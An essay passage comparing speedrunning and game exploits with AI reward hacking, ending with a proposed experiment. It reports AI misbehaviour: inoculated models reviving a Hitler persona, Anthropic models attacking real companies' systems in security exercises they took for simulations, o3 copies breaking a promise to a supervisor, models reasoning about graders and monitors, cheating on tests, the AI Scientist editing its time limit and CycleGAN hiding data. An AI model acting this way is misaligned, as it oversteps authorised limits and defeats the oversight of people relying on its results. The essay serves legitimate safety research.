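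A model inoculated by permitting a behaviour during training can still show that behaviour later when the prompt forbids it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that tended to make it identify as Adolf Hitler, and added the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts. In nine of ten training runs, this suppressed the persona when the line was absent, whereas models without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Restoring the line brought the persona back almost every time. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought it back at substantial rates, although not in every model.

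The Mafia comparison fits least well here. A person who hears that nobody is playing Mafia tonight doesn't take it as a cue to lie, but these models seem to have tied the behaviour partly to the wording of the line, regardless of its meaning. The problem was smaller when GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, which is closer to what happens in reinforcement learning. After this training, in a test with deliberately false trivia answers, the opposite instruction caused no misconduct, though repeating the exact training line still produced it in 11.6% of answers.

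Users can also type the line themselves. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) found that this produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time in their main tests, which mostly involved harmful advice. When they replaced the English line with an invented token that users cannot type, and removed the token after training, the rate fell to 8% or less. They say this hides the behaviour instead of deleting it. They note that Anthropic has nevertheless used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

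### When an exploit becomes a move

Arguably, an exploit reflects badly on a player or a model when it lets down people who were relying on them not to use it. If those people have agreed to the exploit, it lets nobody down and is an ordinary move in the game. A player or model that uses only permitted exploits therefore gets better at finding exploits without practicing betrayal.

The argument applies well to speedrunners. Everyone on an any% leaderboard has accepted the same glitches, and a runner who enters a glitchless race knows to leave them out. The permission covers only the glitches, so a runner who submits a spliced video has still deceived the moderators. It seems reasonable to think that years of using glitches don't change how honest a person is, but the experiments above were on models, not people, so they don't establish this.

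A player who uses a banned exploit in a ranked match has no such defence. The code allows it, but his opponent entered on the understanding that he wouldn't use it, and loses standing as a result. If two friends agreed to allow the same exploit in a private match, it would be a legitimate move. Using the exploit reveals less about a player's character when the developer never enforces the ban and most players ignore it, though a newcomer who believed the published rules still has a fair complaint.

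The argument is weaker when a model can't tell a test from real work. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In a sealed exercise, attacking the target would have been the assigned task.

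Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later judged the models more harshly, especially Claude Mythos 5, which had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, they were much more likely to recognise it as real. Stronger hints that its surroundings were real didn't meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

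So permission mattered to Opus 4.7, but it was wrong about how far that permission extended. For Mythos 5, the simulation looks more like an excuse, as when a person says "it's only a game" after being told that somebody got hurt. Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training and did not attribute the behavior to inoculation. But the case shows that the argument from permission assumes a model can tell when it is in a game, as a Mafia player can tell when the game is over and the lying has to stop. A model that too readily concludes it is in a game can treat almost anything as a permitted move.

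### Who writes the rules

Players usually agree to a game's frame, the shared understanding of what is part of the game and what its moves mean. Someone who dislikes lying can decline to play Mafia, and speedrunners who dislike a rule can argue for a different category. A model's trainers write its frame, and the model can't decline it or check whether it is true.

Trainers can even write the permission after the exploit has happened. In experiments by Wichers and colleagues, the researchers started with hacked answers and then changed the requests so that the answers complied with them. Africa and Holmes describe a related method in which a model produces answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour and is then trained on those answers under instructions that permit it. The equivalent in sport would be a referee who sees a foul, changes the rules to allow it, and then shows the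 player the recording as an example of fair play.

Permission may affect learning even without the learner's consent. A child assigned the part of a bully in a play can still learn acting instead of bullying, even if they didn't ask for the part. But the child knows about the play and can talk to the teacher about it, while the model has only the line in its instructions. Trainers also have a different aim from speedrunners, who are happy to see a glitch they allow in the next record. Trainers usually permit a hack because they don't want the finished model to use it.

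## Why players and agents pursue a score

Speedrunners want more than to see a game's final scene as soon as possible. As Hemmingsen points out, it would be quicker to hack the game so that it opens on that scene. Runners instead play with a controller, which takes far longer, and they exclude anyone they catch doing otherwise. Training gives an agent no reason to turn down a quicker route to its reward, so a runner and an agent may have quite different reasons for using the same glitch to pass through a wall.

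### Choosing the harder way

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that games require players to accept a less efficient method. He published a definition in his 1967 paper *What Is a Game?* and built his 1978 book *The Grasshopper* around it. A game in his sense has a goal that people can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a small ball into a hole in the ground. Its rules forbid the most efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in. Players accept those rules because they make the game possible. Suits called this acceptance the lusory attitude, from the Latin for playing.

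Winning is different from reaching the goal, because a ball can get into a hole in many ways, but a golfer can win only by playing golf. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes Suits on somebody who cheats to get the pot. Suits says this person has replaced the aim of winning with the aim of getting money, rather than found another way to win.

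One objection is that some games seem to allow the most efficient means. Jesper Juul, who studies video games, suggested a footrace in which runners may cut across the middle of the track. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, replies that this would just be a shorter race with its own restrictions, since the runners still couldn't ride bicycles or set bear traps for one another. The same reply works for any% speedruns, which are much like Juul's race in that players may go through walls but must still use a controller.

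Suits also imagined people who keep the goal but drop the attitude. In *The Rules of the Game*, an excerpt from his book, two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, take up sport and break every rule they can get away with. Abdul hires men to raise and lower the tennis net, and Ivan responds with a ball that pierces it. Their last chess match begins normally, but Ivan soon makes an illegal move, Abdul pockets his queen, and Ivan glues Abdul's king to the board. Each man's cheating works only while they are still partly playing chess, and by the end they are simply fighting.

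### Triflers, cheats and spoilsports

Suits described three types of people who fall short of playing a game. Triflers follow the rules but don't pursue the goal, like someone who makes legal chess moves only to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern. Cheats pursue the goal but break the rules. Spoilsports care about neither the rules nor the goal.

A min-maxer in a *World of Warcraft* raid is a player in the full sense, because he wants to beat the enemy and keeps to the rules. At a *Dungeons & Dragons* table, whether he is one depends on what the others want. If they want to tell a story together and he wants only the highest possible damage, he is a trifler at their game, someone who keeps the rules but pursues a different goal.

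Whether a speedrunner is a player or a cheat in Suits's sense depends on which game we mean. In the speedrun itself, he is a player because he accepts both the goal and the category's rules. In Nintendo's game, an any% runner still wants to reach the ending but skips most of what was supposed to come first. He is a cheat there if finishing the dungeons counts as a rule, and a player if only the code does. The same person can therefore be a cheat at one game and a player at another while pressing the same buttons, though Suits's types don't settle the old argument about what the rules of a video game are.

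Somebody who uses a banned exploit in a ranked match is clearly a cheat. Suits adds that cheats still respect what he calls the institution of the game, meaning everything around its rules and goal, such as the opponents, the spectators and the track. The exploiter needs the ranking to keep counting his wins and most other people to keep playing properly. A player who crashed the server whenever he was losing would be closer to a spoilsport.

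The boat in CoastRunners doesn't fit any of these categories. It scored without regard to the race or its rules, much as a spoilsport might, but a spoilsport recognises the game and refuses to take it seriously. Suits contrasted games with work, in which people look for the most efficient means to what they want. The boat's training was work in this sense, if it was either, because nothing in it favoured a less efficient way of scoring.

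### Winning for the sake of the struggle

In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two motives for playing a game, which he calls achievement play and striving play. An achievement player wants to win for its own sake or for something winning brings, such as money. A striving player temporarily takes up the aim of winning because she wants the struggle. She tries just as hard as an achievement player, but she can drop the aim when the game ends.

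Trying to get something without really caring whether one gets it sounds paradoxical. Nguyen's best argument that people do it comes from what he calls stupid games. In Twister, players put their hands and feet on coloured spots until somebody falls over. Falling over is the fun part, but it is funny only if everyone is really trying to stay up, so falling on purpose would ruin it. A player who cared a great deal about staying up would also have missed the point of the game.

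Achievement players and striving players look the same during a game, so telling them apart requires changing something and seeing how they respond. Suppose a couple play the same board game every evening and are evenly matched, and one of them finds a guide that would let her win every time. If she is an achievement player, she has good reason to read it, but if she is a striving player, she has good reason not to, because it would end the close matches she enjoys.

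Speedrunning offers a less tidy test. Hemmingsen describes how runners call a category "dead" once somebody has set a time so good that nobody expects to beat it, and then see no further purpose in competing. That could be because the struggle has gone out of it, but an achievement player would leave too, since there is no record left to take. His figures on participation are more suggestive. When he wrote, the main leaderboard site had active runners for more than 2,000 games, but most of those games had only one or two. First place out of two doesn't impress many people, so it is likely that a lot of these runners enjoy the running. (Some may just like an easy record.)

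### When a measure replaces a person's values

Striving play depends on being able to set the goal aside afterwards. Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes people who can't do this. They start with values that are rich, subtle or still forming, then enter a setting, often an institution, that offers a simple version of those values, usually a number. Eventually the simple version comes to dominate their decisions.

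One of Nguyen's examples is the step counter. A woman buys one because she wants to be healthier, which for her includes sleeping well, seeing friends and having knees that don't hurt. A year later she is walking round her living room just before midnight, on a sore knee, because the counter reads only 9,400. Another example is the ranking of American law schools. Students might once have had to ask what kind of lawyer they hoped to be before choosing a school, but a published ranking lets them skip that question.

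Under Goodhart's law, people can still see that a measure has failed. When a cleaning robot pours away bleach, its owner still wants a clean office. In value capture, the person who would have noticed the failure has changed her mind about what she wants. This can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary change of mind, because people sometimes discover that they love competing over a number. Nguyen answers that even someone who willingly makes the change has accepted values that somebody else designed for general use, when she could have adjusted her own to fit her life.

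His book *The Score* (2026) asks why scores do so much good in games and so much harm elsewhere. Part of the answer is that institutions need numbers that people far away can understand without knowing the particular case, so they leave out details that depend on context. A game's points don't have to inform a distant manager, and a player who dislikes them can choose another game. Some games allow less of that freedom than others. The *World of Warcraft* player who copied the standard build may have been captured, or he may only have wanted to stay in his guild.

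A designer can make a similar mistake when setting an agent's reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to it. The targets in CoastRunners were only a means, but nobody's values changed, because the researchers still wanted a race and the agent had never wanted one.

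### Does an agent want its reward?

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward changes a reinforcement learning agent during training, and can shape it thoroughly without the agent ever coming to want reward. On his account, the natural explanation that the agent wanted points instead is a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning.

Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts a piece of rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led up to that moment, such as recognising rubbish and steering towards the bin. After enough presses, the robot reliably tidies up. If it then works out what the button does and is able to press it, Turner sees no reason why it should. Training has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish, and pressing the button would only train it to press buttons, without putting any rubbish in the bin.

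Turner disputes the common argument that training must eventually produce agents that seek high reward because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, Turner points out, yet most people don't treat that as their main aim in life. Training also selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies the reward. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and nothing in its training had separated running right from seeking the coin, or either of them from seeking the reward.

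Turner himself stated one limit of the argument, which is that it applies to agents that learn habits of action directly. A program that plans by predicting the reward of various futures and choosing the best one does aim at reward in the ordinary sense. The pseudonymous writer gwern has pressed this point, and the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* credits him with the view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

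A language model has read about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about pleasing a grader from the start. Turner had assumed that an agent would learn what reward was only after it had acquired other aims, much as children care about their friends long before they hear about dopamine. He has since accepted that language models differ in this way, and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training alone won't produce a system that tampers with its reward for the reward's own sake.

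### Models that think about their graders

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence from saved copies of a model from a training run for OpenAI's o3. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that cares about the developers' wishes does the same thing as one that cares about the grader's verdict, so the two are hard to tell apart. The same difficulty arises in telling a striving player from an achievement player.

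To change what the model believed, the researchers trained two versions of each saved copy on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and academic papers. One version learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both versions a task in which the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then discovered that it couldn't finish the task without that tool.

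| Saved copy of the model | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The conflict between what the grader wants and what the leadership wants matters because, if the documents had mentioned only the grader, a well-meaning model might have guessed that everyone else wanted the same thing and gone along for their sake.

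The late copy broke its promise nearly as often before reading any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion changed its behaviour little. Believing that honesty was rewarded did change it. But these copies had received no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that people used.

The result counts against a strong version of Turner's view, in which beliefs about reward hardly affect what a trained model does. But it doesn't show that the model valued reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" for any tendency to act on beliefs about what a grader rewards, including when approval is only a means to something else. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, also distinguishes it from reward hacking, since a model can skip difficult tests out of habit without considering who is grading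 them.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, makes a similar distinction between reflexes and flexible pursuit of reward. Claude Fable 5 has verbal mannerisms that probably once pleased an automated judge. It can explain quite accurately why a particular user dislikes them, but it keeps using them. A model that was trying to please its reader would stop. He also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated so much in METR's tests that it got no meaningful score, doesn't cheat when he uses it for his own programming. He compares it to someone who gamed exams at school but doesn't look for a mark scheme at work.

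That is one person's experience, and Bronson Schoen, who worked on the o3 study, objected in the comments that other people see models cheat in everyday coding fairly regularly. Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya had earlier published a study with OpenAI. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) measured how often models reason about graders and monitors that lie outside the task as described. The word "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. The finished o3 reasoned this way in 58.3% of runs on an impossible coding task. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed such reasoning in about 0.03% of the model's turns.

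The two figures come from different models and detection methods, and both count only what a model wrote down. Still, such a large gap is consistent with the setting mattering a great deal. An impossible task is more likely than a request for a recipe to prompt a model to reason about the task's purpose.

### Whose goal it is

Players and agents get their goals in different ways. Speedrunners write their own and argue about the wording. Min-maxers usually adopt a measure that the game's designer supplied, and members of a strict guild may have little say in it, though they chose to join. Trainers choose an agent's reward before there is an agent to consult. Someone who uses a step counter is somewhere in between, because she chose the device but not the goal of 10,000 steps.

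A striving player can also let go of the goal, and usually does when the game ends. Some find this hard, like the *Civilization* players who couldn't stop covering the map with cities. The agent steering the boat had no other goal. If nostalgebraist is right, a language model may seem to drop the grader's standards once its setting no longer resembles an exam. But this change is a response to its surroundings rather than a decision to stop, so something that looks enough like an exam may bring the old behaviour back.

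The designer's intention matters differently to players and AI agents. If Nintendo announced that it had always meant players to hop through that closed door in *Ocarina of Time*, the trick would save just as much time, but it would lose some of its charm if Hemmingsen is right that runners prize subversion. A similar announcement about CoastRunners would have made no difference to the boat. The late copy of o3 is a stranger case, because it was very sensitive to what the grader wanted.

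The harm also falls on different people. A speedrunner mostly bears it himself. One slip can ruin a run of several hours, and Hemmingsen notes that many runners burn out. In a ranked match, an exploit hurts the opponent. A value-captured person harms herself, often without noticing. The boat-racing agent lost nothing, as far as anyone knows, when its boat caught fire, but the researchers did not get an agent that would race. When a language model games a task, the harm falls on whoever relies on the result, and that person may never have seen the scoring rule.

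### A player who sees only the number

Suppose a woman plays CoastRunners with the picture scrambled, so that she can't recognise boats, water or a finish line. She sees only shifting coloured shapes and a number in the corner, and she has been told only that higher is better. After an hour of experimenting, she finds a rhythm of button presses that raises the number every few seconds, and she keeps repeating it, unaware that she is steering a boat in circles around a lagoon.

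Her knowledge is much closer to the agent's than a speedrunner's is. Like the boat, she is unaware that she is exploiting anything, and she didn't choose the goal either. She can't enjoy outwitting the designer because she doesn't know the designer had a plan, and she would be baffled if somebody watching accused her of cheating.

If someone switches off the score, the player will soon stop pressing buttons or ask what has gone wrong. She can also get bored and quit. The trained boat would keep circling, because the reward shaped its policy during training and the finished policy doesn't need it. If Turner is right about agents like this one, the boat never had the player's desire for the score to rise.

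Suppose someone offers to type in a million points for her. If she accepts and leaves happy, she only wanted a high number. If she says that this would spoil it, she is playing a game in Suits's sense, even though she doesn't know which game it is. Perhaps she has come to enjoy working out what the buttons do. A speedrunner, unlike the boat, would turn down the same offer for much the same reason.

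She is a poor match for the late copy of o3, however. Both changed what they did according to what they thought would score, but the copy could read the whole story, including the promise it had made. A closer human match would be a student who understands what the essay is supposed to teach him but writes whatever he thinks will earn a higher mark.

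## What exploiting games teaches about reward hacking

Somebody who has spent years getting Link through walls may read about the boat in the lagoon and feel that they know exactly what is going on. AI developers could use people like that, if the feeling is right, because they need to know where an objective will fail before an agent finds out. The case for it has three premises:

1. A player who exploits a game does what a reward-hacking agent does.
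2. Doing it gives the player knowledge that a description doesn't.
3. That knowledge applies to agents.

A player could learn several quite different things from exploiting a game. The argument that players who exploit games therefore understand reward hacking firsthand is valid only if "knowledge" means the same thing in both cases.

### People who have made the comparison

Jay Bailey suggested in an online discussion of AI safety that the more convoluted speedrun glitches are a good way to build intuition for strong optimisation pressure, where something searches very hard for a high score. Bailey had in mind people who accept that AI may become powerful but who confuse a program that has no bugs in ordinary use with one that holds up even when somebody deliberately drives it into the rare states where bugs appear. Very few programs are of the second kind. Bailey recommended two videos,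 one of them a tool-assisted run of *Super Mario 64* that presses the A button as little as possible.

Another participant doubted that the comparison was very useful, because these tricks depend on knowing how the game is built, which somebody inside the game couldn't know. A third replied that learning agents are famous for finding glitches from within a game, without any such knowledge. That is a good answer, since OpenAI's agent slipped through walls without having read any code. It also means that an agent doesn't need the knowledge that players spent years acquiring.

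Others have gone further than Bailey. One writer on the forum LessWrong thought that Krakovna's list of specification gaming cases read like an inventory of video game exploits, and proposed hiring game designers to write objectives for AI and speedrunners to look for exploits in them. A game designer replied that inventing training objectives seemed to take much the same creative ability as inventing scoring puzzles. The proposal for a glitch detector, *speedrun ruiner research idea*, is based on a similar comparison. Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026), who use speedrunning to test language models in *SpeedrunBench*, write that runners come to understand a game's mechanics more completely than its developers do, and that several studios have consulted runners during development.

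None of these people measured anything, so their claims are hunches, though some of them know both fields. Bailey's version also supports the argument less than it seems to, because Bailey told people to watch the videos, not to learn the tricks. If watching is enough, people can get the intuition without exploiting a game themselves.

### Whether players and agents do the same thing

Under the strict definition of reward hacking, players don't do it. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes it as a property of a trained model, the reward that trained it, and the true reward taken together, so nobody can diagnose it from the model's behaviour alone. A speedrunner is more like a trained model in deployment, and her exploits are closer to what Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call deployment-time specification gaming.

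Dharna and colleagues point to another difference: human players can keep a hierarchy of goals in mind, while the algorithm simply maximises its score. Both objections are correct, but the premise can still hold if it is limited to the claim that a player and an agent can each satisfy a rule without fulfilling its purpose.

Players and agents sometimes even find the same holes. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. When they showed the first results to the game's developers, six of the agents' strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. (The version was out of date, so nobody had fixed them yet.)

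Some of that match comes from the set-up. The researchers gave their agents the same buttons and sticks that people use, let them act only once every five frames, and smoothed their movements so that they couldn't rely on superhuman reactions. An agent with fewer restrictions might have found exploits that no person could use. But the result does show that an exploit can be a weakness in the goalkeeper that any player who looks can find, however that player works internally.

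### What a description leaves out

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something. A reader of the earlier account of *Super Mario World* knows that eating a Chargin' Chuck can send the processor to a meaningless address, but she would probably need many hours of practice to learn how to make Yoshi eat one.

Knowing what an experience is like is arguably a third kind of knowledge. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour while living in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. David Lewis replied that Mary learns no new fact but gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red.

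Studying descriptions of exploits can teach someone to explain a glitch, but not to perform it or, more importantly, to find the next one. Speedrunners publish excellent tutorials, commentaries and annotated code, and someone who studies them can end up explaining a glitch better than many people who can perform it. This weakens the case for learning by doing only if the explanation is all anyone needs.

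### Learning that specifications leave gaps

Players learn that rules have loopholes, and this lesson applies directly to agents. It is also the easiest lesson to learn from a description. Fuchs and colleagues wanted each new agent to find a new way of scoring, so they stopped rewarding shots of the same type as an earlier agent's within two metres of that agent's average position. Suppose an agent shoots from two places five metres apart, half the time from each. Its average position is midway between them, 2.5 metres from both, so the next agent can still earn rewards for exactly the same shots.

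Fuchs and colleagues saw a milder form of this, in which about a third of one agent's shots fell outside its circle. Anybody can follow the example without having played a video game. Years of exploiting games might make a person believe the lesson more firmly, and hold on to it when a colleague insists that a particular reward function is fine. That conviction would be valuable, but it wouldn't mean the person knows something that readers don't.

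### Learning how to find gaps

Skill at finding gaps is the best candidate for useful knowledge that takes practice. *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, an essay on gwern's website, describes it as learning to "unsee". Where an ordinary player sees walls, speed limits and levels in a fixed order, a speedrunner learns to see the memory locations that happen to produce them, much as a burglar may ignore a hotel's locked door and cut through the wall beside it.

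The essay also argues that people who know a system well have more assumptions to set aside. Blind search starts out stupid, but it never had those assumptions. If that's right, a glitch hunter works hard to shed assumptions that a simple agent never had. She then learns little from her skill about how such an agent searches, but that skill may be just what a person needs to anticipate one.

Language models, by contrast, start with assumptions. Fujinuma and colleagues had models write out every button press for a level of *SuperTux*, an open-source platform game, and revise the list over 200 turns. Five models that started without an existing run finished the level in 1,918 to 2,432 frames. When the same models started from a working but slow run of 9,498 frames, they only got it down to between 8,412 and 9,428.

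A runner might recognise this as the trap of polishing a route that everybody already uses. Another possible cause is that one bad edit to a long list of inputs can ruin everything after it, so a model makes small changes to avoid breaking the run. More chances to experiment helped. When the researchers let DeepSeek-V4-Pro try up to 200 versions a turn, it cut the same slow run to 1,847 frames, within 7% of the human record. None of this was reward hacking, because the researchers wanted speed.

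Forward and colleagues note that any% and tool-assisted runners use techniques similar to those of people who attack software, though their goals differ. Training environments are software too, so a good glitch hunter could plausibly learn to test them. Some of what she saw would be familiar. For instance, in one set of experiments, o3 was more likely to hack a task when it had chosen to look at the environment's source code early on. But much of a glitch hunter's skill is specific to particular games and consoles, so someone who knows how *Ocarina of Time* stores Link's position still has to learn how a test suite works.

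### Learning what exploiting feels like

The feeling of pulling off an exploit is what a player most needs first-hand experience to learn, because a description of the moment when a trick finally works conveys it poorly. Backus connects glitch hunting with the wish to master a game and to uncover everything in it, including secrets and bugs.

It is hard to see how this applies to an agent. Nothing suggests that the boat felt anything, and its training is enough to explain why it circled. Nobody knows whether a language model feels anything when it rigs a test. A player who relies on her own experience may wrongly expect an agent to get bored with a trick, or to stop using it once it is no longer funny.

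Lewis's view of Mary somewhat supports the claim. If experience gives people abilities to imagine and recognise, then a player who has felt the pull of an easy score might be quicker to notice an easy score in somebody else's reward function. That is probably the most anyone can say for the claim, and it treats the feeling as a kind of skill, which a test could measure.

### Predicting what an agent will do next

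Predicting an agent's hacks is the hardest test of whether a player's knowledge applies to agents. *MONA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning can discover policies that no human understands. It distinguishes hacks that consist of a single bad action from multi-step hacks, which can be much harder to detect because each step may look harmless. A person who can't recognise a plan while watching it is unlikely to have predicted it.

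Two cases from Dharna and colleagues suggest that game players might foresee some AI exploits and miss others. The AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs its own experiments, hit a two-hour time limit and tried to edit the limit instead of speeding up its code. Many speedrunners would have predicted that. CycleGAN, a program for translating images from one style to another, had to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again. It hid details of each photograph in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see, which let it perfectly restore black dots on a white roof from a patch of map that looked plain grey. Players might not expect this exploit, because the task has no wall or score to make them suspicious.

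Even in a game, knowing the exploits isn't enough to predict which one an agent will use. Fuchs and colleagues trained 20 agents by ordinary reinforcement learning, each from a different random start. Nine learned to use a snapshot from the left and eleven a backhand from the right. Their improved method found many more strategies, but two runs of it produced somewhat different sets. Some agents scored without shooting. This surprised the researchers, whose software recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot.

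A defender of the claim can fairly reply that players only need to foresee more than other people do, which makes the comparison with other people essential. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) suggests that other people may also predict well. Participants whose idea of an algorithm fully matched its actual objective predicted its behaviour correctly 97.5% of the time, and 8% of participants reached at least 80% accuracy with an idea that matched poorly or not at all. In nearly every condition, most people didn't start from the right idea, so arriving at it was the harder part. Exploiting games might help people do that, but being told the objective might help too.

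### The person whose rules failed

AI developers write objectives and then see their systems get around them. Game designers and game masters (the people who run tabletop role-playing games) have been in the same position, while speedrunners have mostly been the ones finding the exploits. Game masters call a player who does this a rules lawyer. According to a column in The Escapist, rules lawyers exploit vagueness when a game's rules are short and overlooked technicalities when they are long. Writing more rules therefore replaces one kind of gap with another, as people who patch reward functions also learn.

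Unlike a reward function, a game master can judge an exploit when a player proposes it. Suppose a spell creates a bucketful of water anywhere the caster can point, and a player asks to create it inside a guard's lungs. The game master can say no, or allow it once because it was funny, and the game goes on. She doesn't need a rule about lungs because she knows what the spell is for. AI training doesn't pause for that kind of judgment, so a model may repeat an exploit thousands of times before anyone looks.

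A game designer's players also understand what she wanted. They usually argue their case aloud, and video game designers can often read about an exploit on a forum the day after somebody finds it. AI agents don't report the exploits they find, so a designer's experience could leave her too relaxed about problems that nobody complains about.

Still, designers have learned how wrong they can be about their own rules, and AI developers need to learn this too. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and then predicted how it would behave. They overestimated its desirable traits and underestimated its undesirable ones. Designers who have watched players exploit their rules every week for years should be less prone to that optimism, although the study didn't compare experienced designers with anyone else.

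The hockey project needed both a designer's and a player's experience. Somebody who knew how the game was supposed to be played had to sort the agents' strategies into exploits and good play. After a fix, testers had to try the old exploit by hand, because the agents' failure to find it again didn't prove that it was gone. The designer's experience is more useful for the developers' main problem, which is saying what they want and noticing when they haven't done so, while the player's is more useful for looking for exploits in the result. Speedrunners who write the rules of a category and then look for ways around them have had some practice at both.

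### How to test the claim

A short search found no study of whether experienced game exploiters predict or spot reward hacks better than other people, though one wouldn't be difficult to run.

Researchers could recruit 100 glitch hunters, 100 equally experienced players who don't look for glitches, and 100 game designers or game masters. These groups would differ in other ways too, such as how many of their members can program. To separate the effect of hunting for glitches from the effect of being told about them, the researchers should also randomly divide 200 people who have never hunted glitches into two halves. For ten hours, one half would look for glitches in an old game while the other half read and watched explanations of the same glitches.

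Everyone would then see 40 new tasks, half of them games, each with its reward function and a sentence about what the designer wanted. The tasks have to be new because too many people have heard about the boat example. The forecasting part could follow *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), in which people watched three complete runs by an agent before predicting its moves in another. Here, participants would watch three runs from early in training and choose which of five descriptions fits the finished agent.

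Next they would watch the finished agents and say which were reward hacking. Half should be honest, including some that look very odd, because otherwise a person could get a perfect score by suspecting everyone. A simple measure is

score = share of hacks flagged − share of honest runs flagged.

Suppose a glitch hunter flags 18 of the 20 hacks but also 12 of the 20 honest runs. Her score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A reader who flags 14 hacks and four honest runs scores 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The reader scores higher despite catching fewer hacks because the score measures how well someone distinguishes hacks from honest runs.

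The researchers should decide beforehand how large an advantage would matter, say 0.1. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two groups of 100 has a standard error of

0.2 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.028,

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.055 either side of the measured difference. A measured advantage of 0.04 or less would therefore rule out one of 0.1.

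A last task could compare players with designers. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote reward functions for a simulated car, and the researchers counted violations such as collisions and driving off the track. Participants here could do the same task. If the game masters' cars crashed less often than the glitch hunters', that would suggest that experience designing games helps people write objectives more than experience exploiting them does.

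The strongest evidence against the claim would be if people who spent ten hours hunting glitches did only as well as those who spent ten hours reading about them, and veteran glitch hunters did no better than ordinary players. If the veterans did better only on the games, that would show that they understand games. Their advantage would have to extend to the other 20 tasks to be much evidence about reward hacking in general.
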